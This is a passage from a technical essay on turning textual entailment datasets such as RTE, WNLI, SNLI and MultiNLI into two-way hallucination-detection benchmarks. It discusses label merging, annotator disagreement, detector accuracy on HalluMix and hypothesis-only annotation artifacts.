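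RTE's definition of entailment changed slightly over time. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis (H) if people would typically infer the meaning of H from that of the text. The revised paper, *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), requires only that a typical human reader "would infer that H is most likely true". Both versions assume common background knowledge. Annotators could assume that a company has a chief executive, but not that Yahoo had bought Overture for $1.63 billion. They labelled a pair False, the name for non-entailment at the time, if any part of the hypothesis could not be inferred.

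Annotators collected the first pairs from seven settings: information retrieval, comparable news articles, reading comprehension, question answering, information extraction, machine translation and paraphrasing. For question answering, they paired a passage from a search system with a statement made from the question and a candidate answer. For paraphrasing, they applied rules that software had learned. One rule rewrote "X was found in Y" as "Y contains X". It turned "The girl was found in Drummondville" into "Drummondville contains the girl", and the pair was labelled False.

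Later competitions used fewer settings and more machine output. *The Second PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues) describes its examples as based mostly on the outputs of actual systems, and *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes the 2007 data the same way. The outputs, both correct and incorrect, came from information extraction, retrieval, question answering and summarization.

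RTE is therefore closer to hallucination detection than SNLI is, and some of its negative pairs look like bad summaries. In the premise of one pair from 2007, two groups are preparing reports for President Bush, while Iran has invited the Iraqi and Syrian presidents to a meeting in Tehran. The hypothesis, that Bush will meet the two presidents in Tehran, takes all its parts from the premise but combines them wrongly. However, the systems behind these pairs are about twenty years old, and annotators often simplified the sentences.

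### Contradicted or only unsupported

In the first three RTE competitions, systems had to decide only whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. In 2007 an optional extra task split the non-entailed pairs into "no" (contradicted) and "unknown". The aim, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *RTE3 pilot* page, was to make systems draw "more precise informational distinctions". RTE-4 and RTE-5 offered both two-way and three-way versions of the task.

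Two pairs from Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, show the difference:

| Premise, in brief | Hypothesis | RTE-5 label | GLUE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French court has found the Swedish car manufacturer Volvo guilty over two children's deaths | Volvo is a car manufacturer from Finland. | Contradiction | Non-entailment |
| Henan and Shandong provinces have each reported thousands of cases of a disease | Shandong is not far from Henan province. | Unknown | Non-entailment |

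The first hypothesis misstates a fact in the source. The second adds a fact that is true, since the two provinces share a border. After relabelling, both count as hallucinated.

Wang and colleagues made GLUE's version of RTE by combining RTE-1, RTE-2, RTE-3 and RTE-5. They left out RTE-4 because it was not publicly available, and they merged neutral and contradiction wherever a dataset had three labels. This merger removed the distinction only from RTE-5, because the main labels of the three earlier datasets had never included it.

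Additions are much more common than contradictions among the negative pairs. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, reports that the three-way labels for the RTE-3 test set were 51 percent entailed, 40 percent unknown and 9 percent contradicted. In RTE-5 the shares were 50, 35 and 15 percent. So 82 percent of the negative pairs in the RTE-3 test set and 70 percent in RTE-5 are unsupported but not contradicted, compared with about half in SNLI. A detector that accepted every contradiction as faithful but made no other mistakes would be 91 percent accurate on the RTE-3 test set and 85 percent on RTE-5.

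Systems of the time had trouble with contradictions. Of the 864 answers Voorhees counted for contradicted pairs, only 101, or 12 percent, were correct. Another 415 were "unknown" and 348 were "entailed". After the merger, "unknown" also counts as correct for these pairs, so the success rate rises to 60 percent.

The organisers also removed many borderline pairs. Giampiccolo and colleagues dropped 19.2 percent of the pairs because annotators disagreed. The usual reason was that the hypothesis was more specific than the premise, or stated as fact what the premise gave as an opinion. A hallucination benchmark ought to include subtle additions like these. At the other extreme, Bentivogli and colleagues removed "unknown" pairs whose two texts were completely unrelated.

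For the pairs that remain, premise 3 of the argument for the two-way mapping is reasonable. RTE's annotators accepted very probable inferences, so a hypothesis that failed this lenient test is unlikely to have the source's full support. The leniency affects the positive pairs instead. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to ignore tense, and one of their True pairs has the premise "Google files for its long awaited IPO" and the hypothesis "Google goes public". In a summary, that hypothesis could be an error, because a company can file for a stock-market listing and then withdraw. Giampiccolo and colleagues' data seems stricter. In one of its pairs, an Italian campaign group asks the government to investigate Sony, and the hypothesis "Italy's government investigates Sony" is labelled as not entailed. GLUE mixes pairs from both datasets, so its RTE labels do not follow a single standard.

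### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two people or things, so readers need common sense to tell which one it means. Changing a word or phrase changes the answer. In "Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was hungry", "he" is John. If "full" replaces "hungry", "he" is Bill. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, consists of such sentences, written by hand so that simple statistical methods would fail on them.

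Wang and colleagues turned the sentences into NLI pairs by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. The original sentence is the premise, and the hypothesis is usually just the clause with the candidate filled in. The label is entailment if the candidate is the right one. The copy of WNLI's training set on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, includes these pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | New label |
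|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was hungry. | John was hungry. | Entailment | Faithful |
| Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was full. | Bill was full. | Entailment | Faithful |
| Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was full. | John was full. | Non-entailment | Hallucinated |
| Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful. | Paul wasn't successful. | Entailment | Faithful |
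| I put the butterfly wing on the table and it broke. | The table broke. | Non-entailment | Hallucinated |

In the sentence about the phone call, "he" could be Paul or George. Paul is the one trying to do something, so he is the one who can succeed or fail. With "available" in place of "successful", "he" would be George.

In the last pair, "it" could be the wing or the table. Readers know that butterfly wings are fragile and tables are not, so they conclude that the wing broke, but the sentence doesn't rule out that the table broke too. Someone using three labels could therefore choose neutral, or contradiction if they assumed that both sentences describe the same breakage. WNLI has only one negative label, which covers both cases.

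### Is a wrong antecedent a hallucination?

The antecedent of a pronoun is the expression it refers back to. An assistant that chose the wrong antecedent in the sentence about the butterfly wing would report a broken table, and a user who saw only the report would be misinformed. Attaching a fact to the wrong person is also a familiar error in summaries, as with "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Both errors are intrinsic hallucinations under Maynez and colleagues' definition, because they misuse material from the source.

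Ordinary readers also largely agree with WNLI's labels, so few of its pronouns are ambiguous in practice. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave online workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then had five of them label each of 145 WNLI test pairs. The majority vote matched the official label for 95.9 percent of the pairs, compared with 93.6 percent for a sample of 500 RTE pairs.

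The objection is that the answer depends more on common sense about pronouns than on what the source states. Strictly, the sentence about the butterfly wing entails neither that the wing broke nor that the table did, because the writer could have meant either. "Faithful" in WNLI therefore means faithful to the likelier reading, and the other reading is sometimes plausible too. In one premise, a bank customer stabs a teller, and the next sentence is "He was immediately taken to the hospital." The hypothesis that the customer went to hospital is labelled non-entailment, although attackers are sometimes hurt too. A careful checker of legal documents might prefer to report that the pronoun is unclear, but a benchmark with two labels gives no credit for that answer.

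On balance, "hallucinated" is a fair label for most hypotheses with the wrong antecedent. Writers expect readers to find a pronoun's obvious antecedent, so the likelier reading is normally part of what a text conveys. But WNLI tests a narrow skill. A detector could resolve every pronoun in it and still fail to flag a date or job title that a summary adds to its source.

Substituting names into sentences also produced some poor test items. In one premise, a farmer stacks his beans in a friend's barn to dry, and the hypothesis says the friend let him "stack Grant and his family in his barn where they would dry". A detector could reject this as absurd without comparing it with the premise. Another premise is "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she was open", with the hypothesis "She saw that Janie was open." The label is entailment, so the hypothesis counts as faithful under the two-way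 mapping, even though the premise doesn't say that Emma noticed.

### Small sets and shared sentences

Wang and colleagues divide the two datasets as follows in GLUE's published files:

| | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,490 | 635 |
| Development pairs | 277 | 71 |
| Test pairs | 3,000 | 146 |

The test labels are hidden. Researchers upload their predictions to GLUE's website, which returns a score. Anyone who relabels the public files can therefore use only the training and development pairs, which total 2,767 for RTE and 706 for WNLI.

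The sizes also suggest that one could restore the lost distinction between additions and contradictions for about a fifth of GLUE's labelled RTE pairs. The development sets of the four competitions add up to exactly 2,767 pairs and their test sets to exactly 3,000, so GLUE's labelled pairs are apparently the old development sets. The three-way labels for RTE-3 cover only its test set, which leaves the 600 development pairs from RTE-5 as the only ones where the distinction could be restored.

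In GLUE's files, 0 means entailment in RTE but non-entailment in WNLI. HalluMix uses 0 for faithful, so relabelling by copying the numbers would reverse every WNLI label. Some detectors agree with HalluMix's WNLI labels about 90 percent of the time, which suggests that Emery and colleagues avoided this mistake.

Some hypotheses in WNLI's development set also occur in the training set, but with the opposite label. For example, a training premise might say that Frank felt vindicated when his rival revealed that he was the winner, while the development premise says that Frank felt crushed. "Frank was the winner" follows from the first premise but not from the second, so a model that has memorised the training answer will get the development pair wrong. Two of the models that Wang and colleagues trained labelled only 7 of the 71 development pairs correctly (9.9 percent), far below the 50 percent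 or so expected from guessing. A detector trained on WNLI could therefore do unusually well or badly on a relabelled version, depending on which pairs the benchmark contains.

About half of the WNLI training pairs are non-entailments, compared with 65 percent of the test pairs. None of the models in the original GLUE paper did better on the test set than always answering "non-entailment", which scores 65.1 percent. Nangia and Bowman report the same score for BERT, a leading language model of the time, and note that several papers dismissed the task as somehow broken. The human results suggest otherwise, as do later model results. HyperAI's leaderboard *Natural Language Inference On Wnli* lists a model with 95.9 percent, the same as the human score.

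### How the format changes the score

In the original Winograd puzzles, the solver chooses which candidate a pronoun refers to, whereas each WNLI example tests only one candidate. Wang and colleagues warn that scores on the two versions may not correspond.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, measured how much the format matters. They used a related set of Winograd sentences from SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, with 554 training and 104 validation examples. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, 60 times in each of six formats. Here are the 75th-percentile accuracies for five of them:

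| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge one sentence with a candidate filled in | 63.5% |
| Same training, but pick the highest-scoring candidate when tested | 67.3% |
| Also see the candidates together during training | 78.1% |
| Also learn to score the candidates relative to each other | 82.0% |
| Fill in a blank, using the model's original training at that task | 86.5% |

The first format, which is the closest to WNLI, scored the same as always giving the more common answer. With the same underlying model and sentences, other formats raised accuracy by up to 23 percentage points. On WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar puzzles, only filling in the blank gave a large improvement, to 67.5 percent. Judging single sentences gave 50.4 percent, and the three intermediate formats gave between 53.0 and 53.9 percent.

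A low score on WNLI is weak evidence that a model lacks common sense, because the model might choose correctly if it were given both candidates. The yes-or-no format is still a fair test of detectors, since a detector in normal use gets one answer and has to judge it without the alternative.

### Seven detectors on RTE and WNLI

Emery and colleagues report each detector's accuracy on the HalluMix items from both datasets:

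| Detector | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Minicheck-7B | 0.966 | 0.902 |
| Quotient Detections | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.870 | 0.766 |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 0.746 | 0.758 |
| Azure Groundedness | 0.852 | 0.568 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.818 | 0.502 |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.678 | 0.488 |

If each dataset supplied about 360 items, half of them faithful, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55. Vertex and Vectara are within this range on WNLI, and Azure is only slightly above it. Azure and Vertex do fairly well on RTE's news passages but score about 30 percentage points lower on WNLI. A general weakness on short texts therefore can't be the whole explanation, and pronouns are the most likely cause.

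These detectors may be able to resolve some pronouns despite their near-chance scores. Vertex and Vectara return a number between 0 and 1, and Emery and colleagues counted anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. Suppose a detector gives right antecedents 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7. It ranks every pair correctly, but at this threshold it accepts every hypothesis, so its accuracy is 0.50. A detector that rejected every hypothesis because the pronoun was ambiguous would also have an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two detectors from each other or from one that guesses, although they would need different fixes.

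The unrelated passages in HalluMix's faithful items further complicate the comparison. A detector may reject "Paul wasn't successful" because of the extra text, even if it would have accepted the claim when given only the sentence about Paul and George.

On RTE, Ragas and Azure, at 0.870 and 0.852, are about as accurate as the imaginary detector that accepts every contradiction and makes no other mistakes. They probably don't behave like that, but we can't rule it out from their scores. Bespoke-Minicheck's 0.966 is above the 93.6 percent that Nangia and Bowman found for human workers. The items are different, so the comparison is loose, but such a high score may partly reflect familiarity with how RTE is labelled. Emery and colleagues suspect that some detectors saw parts of the well-known source datasets in training.

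WNLI is small, but including it can change which detector looks better. Ragas has a slightly higher overall accuracy than Azure, 0.787 to 0.784. If the sources have equal shares within each type of task, WNLI provides one eighteenth of HalluMix, and removing it would leave Ragas at about 0.788 and raise Azure to about 0.797, putting Azure ahead. This matters when choosing between the two for documents with few ambiguous pronouns.

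## Annotator disagreement and the single gold label

Each item in a relabelled benchmark has one label. For pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, that label is at best a majority vote among five people, who often disagreed. If two of the five thought that a hypothesis followed from its premise, the label "hallucinated" is doubtful, however carefully the benchmark defines the word.

### How firm the labels are

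Bowman and colleagues report that all five votes went to the same label for 58.3 percent of the SNLI pairs that were checked, and that 2.0 percent had no label with at least three votes. Williams and colleagues report similar figures for MultiNLI, 58.2 and 1.8 percent. So about two in five of the checked pairs have a gold label that at least one annotator did not choose.

Fleiss's kappa, like Cohen's, measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for more than two annotators. Compare every two annotators who labelled the same sentence pair. If *P*ₒ is the share of these comparisons in which they agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

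κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

SNLI's overall kappa is 0.70. With three equally common labels, *P*ₑ is one third, so annotators must have agreed in about 80 percent of comparisons. Bowman and colleagues also give a kappa for each label against the other two combined, which shows that annotators were least consistent about neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

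These figures also allow a rough estimate of which labels annotators confused. If the labels are equally common, two annotators disagree about whether a pair is neutral in 17.8 percent of comparisons, about whether it is an entailment in 12.4 percent, and about whether it is a contradiction in 10.2 percent. Each disagreement involves two labels and so counts towards two of these figures. Solving for the three combinations gives:

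| Labels chosen by two annotators | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Entailment and neutral | 10% |
| Neutral and contradiction | 8% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 2% |

Merging neutral and contradiction into one hallucinated class makes the second row irrelevant, which removes nearly two fifths of the disagreement. The most common disagreement, between entailment and neutral, remains. Kappa is 0.72 for entailment against everything else, which is hardly an improvement, because annotators agree more often about two classes than about three but would also agree more often by chance.

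Among the pairs that other workers checked, the majority label differed from the writer's in 6.8 percent of cases in SNLI and 5.6 percent in MultiNLI, and about 2 percent more had no majority. Most labels in the training data come from the writer alone, so up to 9 percent of the SNLI labels in a benchmark that draws on that data would probably lack majority support. Fewer would be wrong after relabelling, because some of these writers had only confused neutral with contradiction, and both become hallucinated.

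### What merging does to the votes

Bowman and colleagues print the individual votes for a few SNLI pairs, starting with the vote of the person who wrote the hypothesis. A pair about two smiling men and cats on the floor received N N E N N, where E is entailment, N neutral and C contradiction. A pair about a woman in a fairy costume received N N E C N, and looks more contentious because its annotators used all three labels. When neutral and contradiction are merged into hallucinated, both pairs have four votes for hallucinated and one for faithful.

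| Votes | Original result | Result after merging |
|---|---|---|
| N N E N N | Neutral, 4 of 5 | Hallucinated, 4 of 5 |
| N N E C N | Neutral, 3 of 5 | Hallucinated, 4 of 5 |
| C N N C C | Contradiction, 3 of 5 | Hallucinated, 5 of 5 |
| E E E N N | Entailment, 3 of 5 | Faithful, 3 of 5 |
| E E N N C | No majority | Hallucinated, 3 of 5 |
| E N N C C | No majority | Hallucinated, 4 of 5 |

Merging neutral and contradiction votes into hallucinated never reverses a gold label. A pair with three votes for entailment has at most two for hallucinated, and a pair with three votes for either neutral or contradiction has at least three for hallucinated.

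When no label has a majority of the five votes, the split must be 2-2-1. Entailment then has one or two votes, and neutral and contradiction have three or four combined, so merging them always produces a hallucinated majority. A benchmark that merged the labels before counting could therefore use the 2 percent of pairs that SNLI and MultiNLI exclude from evaluation. It probably should not, because in two of the three possible patterns the majority is only 3 to 2.

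With more annotators, the result can depend on whether neutral and contradiction are merged into "hallucinated" before or after the most common label is chosen. Suppose 45 of 100 people choose entailment, 30 neutral and 25 contradiction. Entailment is the most common label, so merging afterwards gives "faithful". Merging first gives "hallucinated", by 55 votes to 45. Merging first is better for a faithfulness benchmark, since most of these people did not think the hypothesis followed from the premise.

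### Asking more people

A 3-to-2 vote could mean that readers are divided, or only that two of the five were careless. Having more annotators per pair can help tell these apart. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) used 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE competition, and showed each pair to 50 people. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

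If each pair has one true answer and disagreement is only noise, the ratings should cluster around a single point. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could use several, then tested both on ten held-back ratings per pair. Most pairs needed only one cluster, but about 20 percent had a second with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally improved predictions of the held-back ratings. Raters split, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

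Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, they compared two words, then two sentences containing those words, and then a sentence with a paragraph. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. This may be a concern for benchmarks with long source texts, although the increase may partly be due to long texts being more tiring to judge. Evidence for separate clusters of opinion grew between words and sentences, but not significantly between sentences and paragraphs.

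Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 new votes per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's, all with a gold label that had won by three votes to two. Workers had to pass a test and a training phase, and the researchers kept checking their work with pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

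The most common label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. Four examples show what this means for a relabelled benchmark:

| Premise and hypothesis, in brief | Original votes | New votes | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute / is falling to safety with it | E E E N N | 50 E, 50 N | Faithful, now tied |
| A woman is wearing headphones / is listening to music | E E N N E | 7 E, 93 N | Faithful, now hallucinated |
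| Adrin cocks a pair of pistols / is preparing to fire them | N E N N E | 94 E, 5 N, 1 C | Hallucinated, now faithful |
| An admiring description of a woman at a bar / the men there didn't appreciate her figure | C N N C C | 56 C, 44 N | Hallucinated both times |

A detector that accepted the hypothesis about Adrin would lose a point on the original labels for agreeing with 94 people out of 100.

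Nie and colleagues' totals show the minimum number of pairs whose two-way label changed. In the MultiNLI sample, the number of pairs with entailment as the most common label rose from 513 to 741, so at least 228 pairs, or 14 percent of the sample, changed from hallucinated to faithful. In SNLI the number fell from 486 to 421, so at least 65 pairs changed from faithful to hallucinated. Nie and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI's variety of genres may explain the shift towards entailment, but they did not test this.

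These are the most doubtful pairs, so the damage to a whole dataset is much smaller. The 228 pairs are about 2 percent of the MultiNLI development set they came from. Even 100 votes do not always settle the label. When a separate group of 100 people labelled 200 of the MultiNLI pairs, their most common label matched the first group's for 86 percent of the pairs, but matched the original gold label for only 66 percent.

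Merging neutral and contradiction into "hallucinated" can create a majority on pairs where no single label had one, as with the pair about Jahangir and the Mughal prime minister. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, lists another, with the premise that experienced pilots guide some boats and the hypothesis that such pilots are lacking. Of the 100 votes, 48 are for contradiction, 45 for neutral and 7 for entailment, so "hallucinated" gets 93 after merging.

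### Mistakes and real differences

Collecting more votes shows that people disagree, but not whether they have good reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs. Annotators could give a pair more than one label, and they explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and decided which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation.

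In one pair, the premise gives the price of a newspaper preprint as "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels. Those who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations, which left neutral, because the premise gives no maximum price. Two of the other annotators still found the explanation for contradiction reasonable. The two-way label is "hallucinated" whether the correct label is neutral or contradiction.

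By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels that the annotators gave to the 500 pairs were errors. Removing them raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance), from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when a label instead needed the approval of at least two of the other three annotators. Even then, the pairs had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes.

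Annotators withdrew 20 percent of the entailment labels and 25 percent of the contradiction labels as errors, but only 6 percent of the neutral labels. This casts some doubt on ChaosNLI's shift towards entailment in MultiNLI. The typical ChaosNLI worker spent about 13 seconds on a MultiNLI pair, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators averaged about three minutes in the first round alone. The ChaosNLI workers might have withdrawn some of their quick entailment votes if they had reviewed them.

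Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to think about what voting can fix. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ is error caused by the item itself, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting bias, and σᵢⱼₜ is temporary noise from causes such as tiredness. Averaging over many people should cancel most of the last two terms if the annotators don't share a bias. It cannot cancel βⱼ, so if a sentence misleads most readers, the majority label will still be wrong with 100 annotators. Chew and colleagues found evidence for all these sources of error in the VariErr data. They also have a version of the model in which each annotator has their own true label, for cases where several readings are legitimate.

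Doubtful pairs are hard to identify from words such as "not", "every" and "most", even though these words change which inferences a sentence supports. Choi tagged them in all 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and found that such features explain only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. *EVADE* (2025) tries to find errors without human annotators by having language models write and check explanations, following VariErr's procedure. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) estimated that 6 to 21 percent of labels were also wrong in samples from four datasets made for judging consistency with a source text.

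### True and conflicting neutral

A neutral label can hide a disagreement. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, distinguish two reasons for choosing it. A pair is a *true neutral* if the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and a *conflicting neutral* if the annotator finds strong reasons for both. This distinction is based on the annotator's reasons rather than on what the hypothesis adds to the premise. In one SNLI pair without a gold label, two people are embracing, and the question is which way they face. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one is holding the other from behind.

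By the standard of faithfulness, "hallucinated" is the right label for a true neutral. A conflicting neutral is harder to label because the source text supports the answer on one reading and contradicts it on the other. One can argue that support that depends on a favourable reading is not full support. But the ambiguity of the source text is partly to blame, and a detector that accepts the answer may be correct on a sensible reading.

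Nighojkar and colleagues had no record of annotators' reasons, so they used votes instead. They trained five small language models to sort SNLI and MultiNLI pairs into four classes. One scheme put all pairs with low agreement into a "disagreement" class. The other three each kept the majority labels but split one of them, such as neutral, into high and low agreement. They tested two definitions of low agreement: less than 80 percent of the votes for the most common label, and any vote that was not unanimous. The scheme with a "disagreement" class had the lowest F1 scores throughout.

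This is some evidence against putting all contested pairs into one class, but little evidence for two kinds of neutral. Dividing entailment or contradiction also worked better than the "disagreement" class, though nobody proposes that either of those labels has two kinds. The votes are also a poor guide to annotators' reasons. Under the stricter definition, a single vote for entailment would make the pair about the cats a conflicting neutral, although nobody labelled it a contradiction. On the estimate from SNLI's kappas, only about an eighth of all disagreements are between entailment and contradiction. Nighojkar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations would be a better basis than votes, and VariErr has since supplied some.

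### Scoring contested pairs

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs on which annotators largely agree, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Nie and colleagues found that the accuracy of leading models fell from about 0.9 on the pairs with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, saw a similar pattern in newer models. They also read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, got wrong, and found every one at least somewhat ambiguous.

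Filtering also changes the mix of labels in the test. According to Nighojkar and colleagues, neutral is the most common label among pairs with low agreement and the least common among unanimous ones. A benchmark limited to unanimous pairs would therefore have a smaller share of additions and a larger share of denials among its hallucinated items, and it would lose many borderline additions that a detector needs to handle in practice. Filtering after the labels are merged avoids part of this problem because it keeps pairs like the one about the pilots.

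Another option is to keep the contested pairs but report them separately. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested language models as judges on equal numbers of ChaosNLI pairs with low, medium and high disagreement. A detector that does badly only on the high-disagreement pairs may have little wrong with it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would go further and score models against the whole distribution of human judgments. Let *p* be the share of annotators whose label becomes "hallucinated", and *q* the probability of hallucination that a detector gives. The cross-entropy loss for one item is

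−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. For the parachute pair, *p* is 0.5. A detector that gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 0.95 has a loss of 1.52. For the woman with headphones, *p* is 0.93, and the confident detector does better, with a loss of 0.26 against 0.69. Detectors lose points for being sure when people are divided, and for being unsure when people agree.

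This method needs more votes than most NLI pairs have. When annotators are evenly divided, the standard error of *p* is 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. The method also needs detectors that return probabilities, and it gives them better scores for predicting both annotators' mistakes and their considered judgments. Language models could supply extra votes cheaply, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that they tend to make the same errors, so a panel of nine is worth far fewer than nine independent voters. Collecting human votes only where they are needed would also cut costs. For part of its data, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* started with two annotators and added two more at a time, up to six, when they disagreed.

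A faithfulness benchmark may also need to treat the two labels differently. If "faithful" means fully supported, a divided vote is a reason to doubt the support. Nahum and colleagues tried a strict rule that labels an answer inconsistent with its source text if there is even one vote against it. But this rule also counts careless objections. If each of five annotators independently rejects a supported hypothesis by mistake 5 percent of the time, the rule will mislabel 23 percent of supported hypotheses. Requiring four votes out of five for "faithful" would reduce this to about 2 percent, and would still label the parachute and headphones pairs hallucinated.

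## Clues to the label that do not depend on meaning

Whether an answer is faithful depends on its source text, so a test of faithfulness should be impossible to pass without reading the source. Researchers can check this with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that learns and predicts NLI labels from the hypothesis alone, without the source. If it does better than always giving the most common label, the wording of the hypotheses contains clues to the labels.

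### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that such a classifier chose the right one of three labels for about 67 percent of SNLI pairs and 53 percent of MultiNLI pairs. Random guessing would get a third right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six of them. Six of the ten datasets are shown here:

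| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Labels | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 3 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 3 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates about who did what | 2 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | School science questions and answers | 2 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| MPE | Existing photo captions, shortened | 3 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
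| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun filled in | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Each example in MPE, a dataset by Lai and colleagues, has four captions as its premises. The captions come from the same collection as SNLI's, but the hypotheses already existed and were not written to fit a label. The classifier learned nothing useful from these hypotheses, which suggests that the clues arise when people write hypotheses to fit a label. The comparison with SNLI is not quite fair, because MPE has about 10,000 training pairs and SNLI has more than 50 times as many.

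Poliak and colleagues did not test RTE or WNLI. Of the datasets they tested, DPR is the closest to WNLI, since its hypotheses also replace a pronoun with a right or wrong candidate. Most people would reject one of these hypotheses, "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", without seeing the premise. The 2018 classifier could not do this, but a current language model might. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower limit on how much the hypotheses reveal about the label.

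World knowledge can help a reader guess the label of some hypotheses without the premise. SciTail includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and anyone who knows that this is true might guess that the premise supports it. Poliak and colleagues think relying on such knowledge may be justifiable as part of understanding language, though hardly in the spirit of NLI. In a faithfulness test it is a mistake, since a detector that accepts claims because they are true will also accept true additions that are not in the source, such as Mr Juncker's title.

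### Shortcuts in writing hypotheses

SNLI and MultiNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had been given, and Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues to shortcuts the workers took. Contradictions contain many words like "nobody" and "never" because negating a true statement is an easy way to write a false one. For neutral hypotheses, which might be true, workers often added a purpose or a modifier that the premise did not mention. For entailment, where the hypothesis had to be true, they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". The examples in SNLI's instructions follow the last two patterns, with "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral, so some workers may have copied them.

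Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, tested how the way people write hypotheses affects these clues. Professional annotators produced 8,500 training pairs with each of five methods. When they wrote from scratch, as in MultiNLI, a hypothesis-only model was 57.9 percent accurate, even though the researchers had kept warning them against repetitive patterns. When they instead edited a copy of the premise, its accuracy fell to 40.4 percent. The accuracy of a model that saw both sentences fell only from 84.8 to 82.9 percent, so unreliable labels can't explain most of the hypothesis-only model's drop. Writing hypotheses from scratch evidently causes much of the problem.

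### What merging does to the clues

Under the two-way mapping, a negation and an added purpose both suggest "hallucinated" instead of pointing to different labels. General words still suggest "faithful". Only clues that help to tell neutral from contradiction lose their value.

The 2020 paper by Bowman and colleagues counts the words most closely associated with each label in a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs, and gives counts for a two-class version as well. The totals for each word are the same in both, which implies that the two-class version merged neutral with contradiction:

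| Word in the hypothesis | Hypotheses containing it | Contradiction | Neutral or contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 461 | 88% | 95% |
| any | 208 | 81% | 93% |
| never | 90 | 83% | 96% |
| *All hypotheses* | *8,500* | *about 33%* | *about 67%* |

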